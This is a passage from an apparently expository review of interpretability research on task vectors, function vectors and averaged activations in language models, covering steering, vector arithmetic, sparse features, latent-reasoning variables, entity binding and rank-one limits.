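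The timing of the effects is better evidence that the vectors act as instructions. Where both measures were available, the answer first became readable through the lens a median of 12 layers after the best layer for inserting the vector. The model therefore does a good deal of computation between receiving the vector and producing a readable answer, which is consistent with function vectors failing in late layers.

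### Stronger readers, and readings after steering

The logit lens can miss information that middle layers encode in a different form from the one the output step decodes. Nadaf tested for this with a simplified tuned lens, which learns to rescale and shift each coordinate of a layer's states so that they resemble the final layer's states. The test covered 14 steerable but unreadable cases, at least one of which was added because the sentiment task was scored differently. Thirteen stayed unreadable, and the exception's reading rose only from 0.047 to 0.128. However, this lens cannot combine coordinates, and it slightly lowered the average reading in five of the six models. It could therefore easily miss information encoded in another form.

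A second check used trained probes, small neural networks with 1,024 hidden units that predict the answer from an activation. Nadaf trained each probe on 80% of a task's inputs and tested it on the rest, alongside a control probe trained on scrambled answers. To pass, a probe had to place the right answer in its top ten at least 10% of the time and beat the control by at least 5 percentage points. Probes passed in five of the ten cases. In the clearest case, the first-letter task in the instruction-trained Gemma, the probe scored 0.912, the control 0.346 and the logit lens 0.081, so the activation contained the answer in a form the model's output step could not decode.

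The other five cases do not show that the answer was absent. Three concern the colours of objects, which have only about eight possible answers, so a probe can put nearly all of them in its top ten. In all three, the control scored higher than the real probe. The probes also miss answers that the plain lens finds. On plurals in the original Llama, the lens scored 0.700 and the probe 0.056. Most words have their own plural, so a probe tested on new inputs must produce answers that were not in its training data.

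Nadaf also applied the logit lens after steering, which comes closer to the original question, and found that the model families differed. In the instruction-trained Mistral, the reading for object colours rose from 0.012 to 0.918. In the original Llama, the reading for capitals never exceeded 0.078 at any layer after the insertion. Nadaf suggests that in Mistral the vector writes information about the answer in a form the output step can decode, while in Llama and Gemma it redirects processing in a way the lens doesn't detect.

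The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with successful steering. If the later layers include the last one, as they did in the readings before steering, the lens there gives the model's actual scores for the next token. A model that is about to name the right capital nearly nine times in ten should usually give it a high score. A likely reason for the mismatch is that steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in up to five generated tokens, whereas the lens reading counts only one particular token in the next position. An output of "the city of Paris" would count as successful steering, even though the lens might not show "Paris" as the next token.

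Mistral's high readings may likewise come from its last layers, where any correct answer would show up. The model families may therefore differ in how they begin their answers rather than in how the vector works. Mistral's readings also vary, and its reading for capitals rose by only 0.078.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

Even if a vector is unreadable on its own, its relations to other vectors may reveal some structure. Todd and colleagues tested this with tasks on lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", First-Copy asks for Italy, First-Capital for Rome, Last-Copy for France and Last-Capital for Paris. They built a vector for the fourth task from the other three:

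Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

The sum works if one part of each vector specifies which item to choose and another specifies what to do with it. Then (last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy) leaves last + capital. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on eight such tasks, including queries that the model gets wrong even with examples.

| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Its own function vector | Vector built by arithmetic |
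|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Capitalise the first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Product to company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

On capitals, vector arithmetic gave nearly twice the accuracy that the model reached with ten examples, and four times the accuracy of the vector extracted from Last-Capital prompts. On French, it almost completely failed. Todd and colleagues suggest that arithmetic works where choosing a word and transforming it use separate mechanisms. The success on capitals would be more convincing alongside a test of the First-Capital vector alone on the same lists, because the last country is nearest the insertion point and the model might pick it without being instructed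 to.

A weighted average of two task vectors does something different. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, combined pairs of vectors in Llama-3 8B:

v = λ v_1 + (1 − λ) v_2

Given an average of the vectors for translating a number into German and into Italian, the model assigned probability to both translations in a single run. The two correct answers were usually the most probable outputs, but irrelevant outputs together took a large share of the probability. Prompts that mixed examples of both tasks produced fewer irrelevant outputs, and the probabilities followed the mixing ratio more closely, so averaging the vectors does not fully reproduce what the model does with mixed examples.

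Xiong and colleagues also extracted vectors from prompts that mixed examples of different tasks. In a two-dimensional projection chosen to separate the tasks, these vectors lay between those of the pure tasks, at positions that reflected the mixture of examples. We would expect this if each example contributes its own vector to a weighted sum, as Wang and colleagues found for function vectors. A single vector can therefore support two tasks at once.

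### Breaking a vector into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to task vectors made by averaging the states at the arrows in example prompts. Most of their analysis concerns vectors from layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B, which has 18 layers.

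Passing a task vector directly through the autoencoder worked badly. It returned more than ten features on average, most of them unrelated to the task, and the rebuilt vector had less effect than the original. An average of many states differs from any single state, and the autoencoder had learned only from single states. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore developed a procedure they call task vector cleaning:

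1. Take the autoencoder's feature weights θ for the task vector as a starting point.
2. Build a vector v_θ from those weights and add it to a batch of zero-shot prompts.
3. Measure the loss L(θ), which is high when the model gives the right answers little probability.
4. Adjust θ to minimise L(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁, where the second term penalises the total size of the weights and pushes unneeded ones to zero.

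Across several Gemma models and autoencoders, cleaning removed 50–80% of the active features while keeping the vector's effect on the loss. Because the procedure optimises performance on the task, it could select features that work when inserted but the model does not normally use. The features' behaviour in ordinary text is evidence against this. One antonym feature becomes active at "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. In example prompts, 89.8% of the total activation of these "task-execution" features occurs on the arrows, where the model is about to answer.

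Adding a single execution feature to a zero-shot prompt usually helped one task, or a few closely related ones. Translation tasks shared a feature and seemed to need another to specify the language. So a task vector can combine parts, some of which serve several tasks.

Kharlapenko and colleagues found a second group, "task-detection" features, one layer earlier. About 97% of their activation falls on the answers in the examples, where a task has just been completed. Removing these features substantially weakened the matching execution features for most tasks, but had unusually little effect for two: naming a person's profession and forming "-ing" verbs. These findings plausibly explain how the vector forms, but a few features do not explain the whole behaviour. In a wider search, about 500 nodes, each a feature at one type of token, were needed to preserve 60% of the model's performance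 relative to having none of them.

### Separating the labels from the choice between them

For classification tasks, Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, published in October 2026, divide a vector into parts defined in advance. They use the same two roles that earlier work had assigned to attention heads: recognising the set of labels and choosing among them. If u_y is the output-step vector for label y, the two directions are

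recognition = the sum of u_y over all the labels

learning = u_y − the mean of the other labels' vectors

Horiba and colleagues start with a difference-in-means vector, which they build from 256 queries with and without either an instruction or examples. They project it onto the two directions and keep whatever is left over as a residual. Then they change the weights of the first two parts:

v(α, β) = α v_recognition + β v_learning + v_residual

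Setting both weights to 1 restores the original vector. For each layer, they tried 42 pairs of weights between 0 and 2, then tested the best layer and weights on 500 new examples. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | From instructions: original | Reweighted | From examples: original | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 0.4% | 84.2% | 69.8% | 85.0% |
| Subjective or objective | 55.2% | 61.6% | 58.4% | 64.4% |
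| Financial sentiment | 45.2% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 62.8% |
| News topic | 14.8% | 65.8% | 57.6% | 67.6% |

Accuracy rose in all 16 comparisons, including those with the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, by an average of 43 percentage points for vectors from instructions and 8 for vectors from examples. These gains somewhat overstate the new method's advantage, because Horiba and colleagues chose the layer to suit the reweighted vector and tested the original vector at the same layer.

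The layers also help explain the largest gains. In six of the 16 comparisons, including both film-review results in the table, the last layer worked best. No later layer can process the vector there, so the vector can only shift the word scores in much the same way for every query. The jump from 0.4% to 84.2% therefore means that the model's state already contained most of what it needed to classify the reviews, but other words were outranking the labels. The smaller model's best weights on two tasks also support this explanation, since they are large for the recognition part and small for the learning part.

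In separate tests on two tasks with two labels each, adding only the recognition part changed the model's preference for label words over other words but barely affected which label it favoured. Adding only the learning part changed the preference between labels. These results follow partly from the definitions, since both directions come from the labels' output vectors, but they show that the parts also keep their roles when inserted before the last layer.

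Horiba and colleagues also repeated the search with random directions in place of the two chosen ones. Random directions improved accuracy too, as one might expect when a search keeps the best of 42 settings. The chosen directions did clearly better than random ones for vectors built from instructions, but less so for vectors built from examples. On a harder task, recognising implied commitments and refusals in Japanese financial text, reweighting helped the 1-billion-parameter Llama in its later layers and did little or nothing for the 8-billion-parameter one.

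## Averaging to find a variable inside a computation

The vectors described so far carry information about which task a model is doing. Researchers also use averaging to find the value of a quantity within the task. In (3 + 4) × 2, for example, the task is to add and then multiply, and the quantity might be the sum, 7. Averaging over many problems of this form keeps information about the task but loses the 7, because the sum varies between problems. To find the 7, researchers have to average over problems in which the sum is 7.

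### Grouping prompts by a value

Suppose a model stores a variable Z, here the sum, in a state h. The group mean and the difference-in-means vector between two groups are

h̄(z) = mean of h over the prompts in which Z has the value z

d(z → z′) = h̄(z′) − h̄(z)

The test has four steps.

1. Group the problems by their sum. The group for 7 contains 3 + 4, 2 + 5 and 1 + 6, and the group for 8 contains 3 + 5, 2 + 6 and 4 + 4.
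2. Average the states in each group.
3. Run the model on (3 + 4) × 2, and either replace its state with h̄(8) or add d(7 → 8) to it.
4. Check whether the answer changes from 14 to 16.

The prompt still contains 3 and 4, so only the inserted vector can explain an answer of 16. Any other wrong answer would show only that the intervention disrupted the model. Inserting h̄(7), computed from other problems, should leave the answer at 14.

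The rest of the problem has to vary within each group. If every problem multiplied by 2, a sum of 8 would always occur with an answer of 16, and the vector might encode the answer instead of the sum. If the multipliers vary, the same vector should give 16 in (3 + 4) × 2 and 24 in (3 + 4) × 3.

### Intermediate values in a latent-reasoning model

Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as text, but CODI trains a model to reason in hidden vectors, using the state from each step as the input to the next. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues applied CODI to Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with six latent steps. The same model also learned to reason in words, and training made its states just before the answer more similar across the two modes.

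On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this model scored 36.7% when it answered directly and 41.6% when it used the latent steps. It can therefore solve many problems without them, which limits how much changing a latent vector can affect its answers.

The experiments used 20 problem templates with three steps each. In one template, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each of the 8 members recruits 2 more people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed the first intermediate value at the third latent vector and the second at the fifth. Both values had high probability even on problems that the model got wrong.

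To test whether the model uses these values, Cywinski and colleagues overwrote one latent vector at a time. They replaced it with an average over other prompts with the same intermediate values, an average over prompts with different ones, or a random vector. At the third and fifth positions, same-value averages left accuracy unchanged, while different-value averages clearly lowered it. At the other positions, neither kind of average changed accuracy.

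The same-value result shows that these averages kept the necessary information from the two positions. The different-value result shows that the numbers matter there, but a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the model calculated with the new number. Cywinski and colleagues therefore replaced the fifth vector with an average for a particular second value and checked whether the model gave the answer implied by that value. In the team problem, changing 16 to 20 should change the answer from 24 to 28. The model gave the implied answer much more often than with a random vector, even when the average came from other templates, but the rate was "not very high".

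A further test averaged the prompt's activations over 50 versions of each template to remove the numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for an intact prompt. Averages of latent vectors from other prompts worked equally well if those prompts shared the same value, but didn't help if the value was different. So the stored values account for part of the model's performance, and the rest depends on the prompt.

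Not every step of this work used averaged vectors.

| Step | Activations used |
|---|---|
| Reading values with the logit lens | Single activations |
| Same-value and different-value replacement | Averages over other prompts |
| Changing the second value to get a new answer | Averages for that value |
| Removing the numbers from the prompt | Averages over 50 versions of a template |
| Restoring the latent vectors | Single originals in one condition, averages in the other two |

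*Scratchpad Thinking*, a separate study of CODI, reports a similar pattern, in which even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps carry out operations. The two studies probably refer to the same steps, because Cywinski and colleagues' first vector comes from the token that opens the reasoning, so steps two and four produce their third and fifth vectors.

### When the intermediate value is missing or unused

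The procedure can find a variable only if the model computes it. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on chains of the form

s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

where each step multiplies the previous result by a new input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. They patched single activations, not averages. With two or three steps, the models formed the intermediate values. With four or more, usually only the last one or two were readable. When the modulus was a prime number such as 41, accuracy fell sharply and even the last intermediate value disappeared from the latent steps.

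Liang and Pan attribute the difference to how much information each step discards. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so much of the earlier history no longer matters. With a prime modulus, two states never merge in this way, so the model has to track the whole chain. A researcher who looked for the second of ten intermediate values might find nothing because the model had used a shorter computation, not because averaging had failed.

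Liang and Pan's two-step problems also show that being able to read a value at a position doesn't establish that the model uses it there. The intermediate value was readable at all six latent positions. But when they corrupted one of the inputs to that value, restoring the clean state helped correct the answer only at the start of the latent reasoning and at its first two steps.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) challenge the logit-lens evidence. They trained a comparison model with fixed, learned tokens in place of latent vectors that feed into one another. Its states decoded to correct intermediate values more often than CODI's did, so readable values are not a sign of CODI's particular way of reasoning. Removing the latent vectors lowered their CODI model's accuracy on arithmetic from 41.8% to 25.6%, so the model used them there, but accuracy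 on a graph-searching task stayed at 80.0%. The decoding result is less of a problem for the replacement tests, which measure how a value affects the answer.

### Steering with the difference between positions

In follow-up blog posts, another researcher averaged CODI's states at each latent position and steered with the difference between two positions, such as the first minus the fifth. Adding these differences to the hidden states generally lowered accuracy, and at later positions the effect was similar to that of random vectors. Adding differences to the cached keys and values, which the model reads when it answers, raised accuracy for some pairs of positions, but most pairs did worse than random vectors, and accuracy fell as the steering strength increased.

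The author suggests that the average differences may be too noisy to give a meaningful direction. The comparison between the two methods was also uneven, because a change to a hidden state reaches the answer only through another latent step. When the author added such a step after changing the cache, the cache change also did no better than a random vector. The author tested so many pairs, signs and strengths that a few of the gains could also be due to chance.

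These experiments test something different from the replacement tests. Averaging over all problems at the fifth position mixes their second values, so the values largely cancel and the remaining vector describes the position or the kind of step. The poor steering results are therefore little evidence against the finding that particular positions store particular numbers.

### A variable with a continuous range

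Some variables are continuous, such as verb bias. English speakers can say "gave the child the ball", with two objects, or "gave the ball to the child", with a preposition. Verb bias is how strongly a verb favours one structure over the other, and it can take any value between 0 and 1. Speakers also tend to repeat a structure they have just heard, an effect called structural priming.

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, used both effects to test whether an averaged vector carries verb bias. They worked with 22 verbs and report their main results for Llama 2 13B. For each verb and structure, they gave the model sentences of that kind and recorded its state at the verb of the last one. Each vector was an average over ten such sequences. They added it at the verb of a new sentence that had no preceding context and used a different verb. The outcome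 was the model's preference for the prepositional version:

preference = p(prepositional) / (p(prepositional) + p(double object))

From layer 15 onward, vectors from prepositional sentences raised this preference for every verb, and vectors from double-object sentences lowered it. At layer 10, both kinds of vector often shifted the preference in the same direction.

To isolate verb bias, Zhou and colleagues reduced the 2,200 vectors to 50 coordinates and fitted a regression that predicted each verb's bias from them. If β is the list of regression weights, η the current prediction and η* the desired one, the smallest edit that reaches η* is

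Δz = β (η* − η) / ‖β‖²

For example, if β = (3, 4) and the prediction has to rise by 5, the edit is (0.6, 0.8), since 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The actual regression predicts bias on a transformed scale that keeps it between 0 and 1. The main experiments edited only the five most influential coordinates.

Zhou and colleagues then plotted the model's preference against the original bias of the verb that each vector came from.

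| Edit to a verb with bias b | New bias | Slope of the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | b | Positive |
| Flip | 1 − b | Negative |
| Fully prepositional | 1 | Nearly flat |
| Fully double-object | 0 | Nearly flat |

Flipping the bias reversed the differences in sentence choice between verbs, and giving every verb the same bias nearly removed them. Vectors from prepositional sentences still produced a higher preference overall, so the edit had not erased the structure of the original sentences.

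With only 22 verbs, the regression might have learned to recognise individual verbs. Zhou and colleagues checked this by fitting it on 21 verbs and predicting the bias of the remaining one. The correlation between predicted and true bias reached about 0.8 near layer 10 but was weak up to layer 7. This supports the result in the middle layers but leaves more doubt about layer 5, where the edits already affected sentence choice.

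The averaged vectors did not reproduce one feature of priming. In people, and in language models that read the actual sentences, a surprising structure primes more strongly than an expected one. A prepositional sentence should therefore have its largest effect when its verb usually takes two objects, which would make the slope for unedited vectors negative, but it was positive. The vectors did contain a signal that combined the verb's bias with the structure it had appeared in, and editing that signal from layer 15 onward shifted preferences roughly as an account based on surprise predicts. Zhou and colleagues limit their conclusion about the unedited vectors to those extracted by their procedure, at the verb alone.

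### Binding names to places

An older use of mean differences concerns how a model keeps pairs of things together. If a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a model has to connect Alice with Paris and Bob with Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that it adds a matching label to both members of a pair. In their notation, the state at country a in pair k is

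Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

where f_A(a) represents the country and b_A(k) is the label. The states at the names have the same form. Averaging over 500 samples with different names and countries cancels the first term in the difference between pairs:

Δ_A(1) = mean state at the second country − mean state at the first country ≈ b_A(1) − b_A(0)

Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the labels, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt did this in LLaMA 30B for the countries, the names or both. The table gives accuracy measured against the original text.

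| Labels swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

The score compares only the two cities in the text, so a confused model would get about half the questions right. Scores near zero mean the model consistently chose the other person's city. Swapping both sets of labels makes the pairs match again, and accuracy recovers, which is strong evidence against general damage to the model.

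The labels were not specific to this wording. On three-pair versions of the capitals task, difference vectors from a task about favourite foods gave an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.88 for the task's own vectors and about 0.31 for random ones. But vectors from a task with sentence-long biographies reached only 0.47, and a model answering multiple-choice questions appeared to join each letter directly to its option, without a separate label.

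### What averaging can blur

Averaging removes only what varies independently of the chosen variable, so anything that changes along with that variable stays in the vector. In the verb-bias experiments, all vectors from one verb share the same bias value, so a property of verbs that correlates with bias, such as some aspect of meaning, could contribute to the fitted direction. Predicting the bias of new verbs doesn't rule this out, because the other property may correlate with bias in those verbs too.

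The binding labels have a similar complication, because the second country differs from the first in both its label and its place in the list. Feng and Steinhardt showed that changing the apparent positions of the states barely affected the answers. However, a state can carry information about order apart from its position in the text. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found directions that mainly encode the order of the items, and changing the states along them changed which items the model paired. The "label" may therefore largely encode order.

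Averaging can also hide a variable that the model stores differently in different contexts. Suppose raising the sum from 7 to 8 changes a state by (1, 0) in problems about people and by (−1, 0) in problems about money. The average difference over equal numbers of both is (0, 0), even though the model stores the sum in every problem. So if steering with an averaged vector fails, that is weak evidence that the variable is absent.

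A model asked what Tim loves after reading "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" might look up the fourth clause, look for the clause that contains "Tim", or follow a pointer to "tea". All three methods give the same answer, so *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) separated them by patching single activations from prompts in which each method would select a different item. In Gemma 2 2B, with 20 clauses, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. A formula combining all three methods matched the model's predictions with an average similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.44 for position alone.

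Averaging over many names and foods at a fixed place in the list would remove most of the information that depends on particular words. It would keep the positional signal, which is the least precise of the three signals in the middle of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also averaged the model's output scores for each position and found that the scores were spread broadly around the middle positions. That spread could come from a signal that is vague on every prompt, or from one that picks a single clause each time but often misses by a place or two. Both would produce the same average, so telling them apart requires looking at individual runs.

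## Theory and small trained models: what one vector can represent

Nobody has a full list of the tasks a released language model was trained on, and most of those tasks have no formula for the best possible answer. When inserting a vector fails, it is hard to tell whether the vector lost part of the task, the model lacks the ability, or no single vector could represent the task. Some researchers therefore train small transformers from scratch on tasks they define themselves. They know every task in the training data and can calculate the ideal prediction for any prompt, so they can test claims about task vectors exactly. These models are much simpler than language models, and the results carry over only if the two work in similar ways.

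### When a task vector forms

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on three kinds of task. In linear regression, each prompt has its own hidden list of six weights, w, and each example pairs a random input x with the answer y = w · x. The other two tasks used y = sin(w · x) and an arithmetic rule on whole numbers, y = (ax + b) mod 1000, with nine combinations of a and b.

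Every prompt began with a placeholder token. To test for a task vector, Yang and colleagues took the state at an example's answer and copied it over the placeholder's state in a prompt that contained only a query. In a three-layer model trained on regression, this gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guesses made without any information about the task. Prompts with real examples gave a somewhat lower error. The model had therefore formed a usable task vector, although it was trained only to answer correctly after real examples.

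That result used 50 prompts for each task. With one prompt, insertion did no better than guessing, but it improved steadily with more prompts. Yang and colleagues explain that more prompts give a purer vector, which implies that they average the states, although their formula uses the prompts only to choose the layer. They suggest that one prompt is not enough because regression weights vary continuously, so two different tasks can be almost identical.

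The best layer was the middle of three for regression, the third of six for the sine task, and one of the last for the arithmetic rule. In regression models with five or six layers, inserting the vector at any single layer gave results close to guessing, though the models still learned from real examples. Yang and colleagues think that a deeper model can calculate something close to the least-squares solution directly from the examples for each query, without storing a summary of the task.

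Their experiments with restricted attention support this. When each token could attend only to the last three, five or seven tokens, the model had to use its states to pass along information about earlier examples. Task vectors became clearer and more stable, while accuracy with real examples fell slightly.

The prompt format mattered even more. Task vectors appeared only when each answer directly followed its input. With an arrow token between them, as in the prompts of Hendel and colleagues, four extraction methods found almost nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest that language models have learned what an arrow means from ordinary text, whereas in their small models the arrow always appears in a fixed place and carries no information. In any case, a model can learn from examples without encoding the task in a single state that a researcher can transfer.

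Yang and colleagues then changed the training objective to

loss = error after real examples + error on a lone query with the vector inserted

and fixed in advance the layer that supplies the vector. In eight-layer models, ordinary training left insertion close to guessing on all three tasks. With the added term, insertion did almost as well as real examples, provided the chosen layer was in the middle or later, and accuracy with real examples did not suffer. The models also coped better with some unfamiliar prompts. On the arithmetic task, for example, they adapted much better when the rule changed partway through the prompt. On regression, the benefit was slight.

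A single vector can therefore represent each of these tasks, but ordinary training often spreads the information over several layers or positions. Failure to extract a working vector from a model is thus only weak evidence that none could exist.

### A task vector as one combined example

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose a limit on what a single vector can do. Their "linear combination conjecture" is that an inserted task vector acts as one example, which the model has made by combining the examples in the prompt. They derive it for linear-attention transformers, which ordinary algebra can describe in full because they omit the softmax, the nonlinear step that normally turns attention scores into weights.

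In this model, a prompt of the form "x_1 → y_1, x_2 → y_2, …" leads to the following computation.

1. The first layer joins each input x_i with its answer y_i.
2. The same layer writes a weighted sum of the examples at each arrow. The state there contains x_tv = Σ β_i x_i and y_tv = Σ β_i y_i, where β_i is the weight of example i.
3. Later layers use the examples to estimate the matrix that turns inputs into answers, and apply it to the query.

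In the simplest case, the estimate from n real examples is

W = (1/n) Σ y_i x_iᵀ

After insertion into a prompt without examples, the model has only the combined pair, so the estimate and the prediction for a query x_q become

W′ = y_tv x_tvᵀ

W′ x_q = (x_tv · x_q) y_tv

The dot product x_tv · x_q is a single number, so the query can change the size and sign of the prediction, but the prediction always lies along y_tv. A matrix whose outputs all lie along one vector has rank one.

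A task that swaps two items shows the problem. Let e_1 = (1, 0) and e_2 = (0, 1), and suppose the examples are e_1 → e_2 and e_2 → e_1. Their average is the example (1/2, 1/2) → (1/2, 1/2), and the resulting matrix has 1/4 in every cell. The table compares this matrix's predictions with those from the real examples and from a combined example that weights the first pair 0.8 and the second 0.2.

| Source of the matrix | Prediction for e_1 | Prediction for e_2 |
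|---|---|---|
| Two real examples | (0, 1/2) | (1/2, 0) |
| Averaged example | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Example weighted 0.8 and 0.2 | (0.16, 0.64) | (0.04, 0.16) |

With real examples, the larger coordinate is always the correct one. The averaged example gives both items the same output, in which the two coordinates are tied. The unevenly weighted example favours e_2 for both items, so it is right for one and wrong for the other. Averaging task vectors over many prompts doesn't help, because the average of several combined examples is another combined example.

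Dong and colleagues prove the general result that, for nonzero vectors x and y, a rank-one matrix W can satisfy both Wx = y and Wy = x only if y = x or y = −x. A rank-one matrix has the form W = abᵀ, so Wx = (b · x)a = y. Then y is a multiple of a, which means Wy = (b · a)y. Since Wy = x, we have x = (b · a)y. Applying W to both sides gives y = (b · a)²y, so b · a is 1 or −1, and therefore y = x or y = −x.

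Some evidence suggests that language models combine examples in a similar way. Dong and colleagues used gradients to trace which attention links mattered most, and found that just before the best layer for insertion, the final arrow takes information from the answers of all the examples. Wang and colleagues found that function vectors are close to weighted sums of single-example vectors, which is consistent with this.

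The theory may also explain why Yang and colleagues found no task vectors at arrows. In the linear model, the sums at the arrows do not improve predictions, and models trained with and without arrows perform about equally well. The sums become useful if training randomly deletes tokens, because they then serve as a backup for lost examples.

### Two-way tasks in real language models

To test the limit, Dong and colleagues merged tasks with their reverses. A prompt might show "a → A, B → b, c → C" and then ask for the partner of "D". Each query still has one right answer, but the model has to work out the direction from the query. The table compares Llama 7B's accuracy when the prompt contains ten examples with its accuracy when it is given a task vector taken from such a prompt.

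| Task | One way: examples | One way: vector | Reverse: examples | Reverse: vector | Both ways: examples | Both ways: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English to French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| English to Italian | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Verb to "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
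| Present to past | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Antonym | – | – | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Copy a letter | – | – | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On the eight tasks that merge two directions, six of which are in the table, the vector scored 0.19 to 0.45 lower than real examples. Letter case gives the clearest result, because real examples work perfectly while the vector usually produces the right letter but not reliably in the right case. The past-tense result is less informative because the model also did poorly with real examples.

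Antonyms and copying are the two exceptions, and Dong and colleagues match them to the two cases that the proof allows. Copying is y = x, and they treat antonyms as y = −x, as if "small" were the negative of "big". This would explain Todd and colleagues' earlier finding that inserted vectors can produce antonyms in both directions.

### How far the limit applies

The rank-one argument in this explanation rules out too much. A rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of one fixed vector, so it could not turn 26 small letters into 26 different capitals, yet the averaged vector did this with 0.91 accuracy. The exceptions have the same problem, because the proof covers only one pair at a time. A rank-one matrix could reverse "big" and "small" if their vectors were exact opposites, but it could not also reverse "hot" and "cold" unless the vectors for all four words lay on one line, and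 it could not copy a whole alphabet.

Most of the mapping must therefore come from the model's own weights, as Todd and colleagues argued when they described the function vector as a trigger. Any limit in real models concerns how the vector selects among procedures the model already has.

A simpler account fits the table about as well as the rank-one account, and the accuracy figures can't distinguish the two. A prompt with examples in both directions may produce a mixture of the vectors for "make upper case" and "make lower case". Xiong and colleagues found that such a mixture makes a model favour the answers to both tasks at once, which here would mean the right letter in either case. Antonym prompts would avoid this mixture if the model has one procedure that works in both directions.

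The limit also depends on details of the linear model. If the two examples in the swap have weights of 1/2 and −1/2, the combined example gives (−1/4, 1/4) for e_1 and (1/4, −1/4) for e_2. The larger coordinate is now correct for both inputs, even though the matrix still has rank one. Such weights may be rare, since nearly all the weights Wang and colleagues measured were positive. A model could also add the query to the prediction, which the residual stream makes easy. Adding the query to the output of the rank-one matrix −(e_1 − e_2)(e_1 − e_2)ᵀ gives exactly the swap.

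Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis relies on linear attention and synthetic tasks, and that it does not fully cover interactions across layers, normalisation or multiple heads. They checked that a task vector performs like one example in a small linear model, but they used only rank-one tasks, which cannot reveal the limit on what one vector can represent.

In a language model, a task vector is only loosely comparable to a single example. On Llama 13B, a task vector inserted into a prompt without examples scored 86% on algorithmic tasks and 85% on linguistic ones, while one real example scored 74% and 56%. The vector may do better because it combines ten examples and so carries more information than any one of them. If so, it matters less that the vector takes the place of a single example.

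In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained vectors by gradient descent instead of taking them from the model's activations. On average over seven tasks, including antonyms, a trained vector inserted in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B matched or beat real examples. They also found that the later layers act on an inserted vector almost linearly, mainly by rotating it towards the relevant answers or, when it is inserted late, by changing its length. This does not bring back the rank-one limit, because the layers can treat the vector almost linearly while still using the query in complicated ways. It is unclear whether a trained vector could handle the merged tasks, since antonyms were the only one of the seven tasks that maps words in both directions.

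Dong and colleagues propose inserting several vectors as a remedy. They put a few real examples back into the prompt and replace the state at each arrow with a task vector from a different ten-example prompt, so the model has several combined examples to use. The table shows accuracy on the two-way tasks for Llama 13B.

| Real examples in the prompt | No vector | One vector, at the last arrow | A vector at every arrow |
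|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50.7% | – |
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors add only one or two points, about as much as the scores vary between repeated trials. Restoring four real examples adds about 20 points. Dong and colleagues argue that the gain is small because the last arrow has the most influence on the answer, since only it can draw on the whole prompt. The remedy is consistent with their theory but gives it little support.

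### States between task vectors

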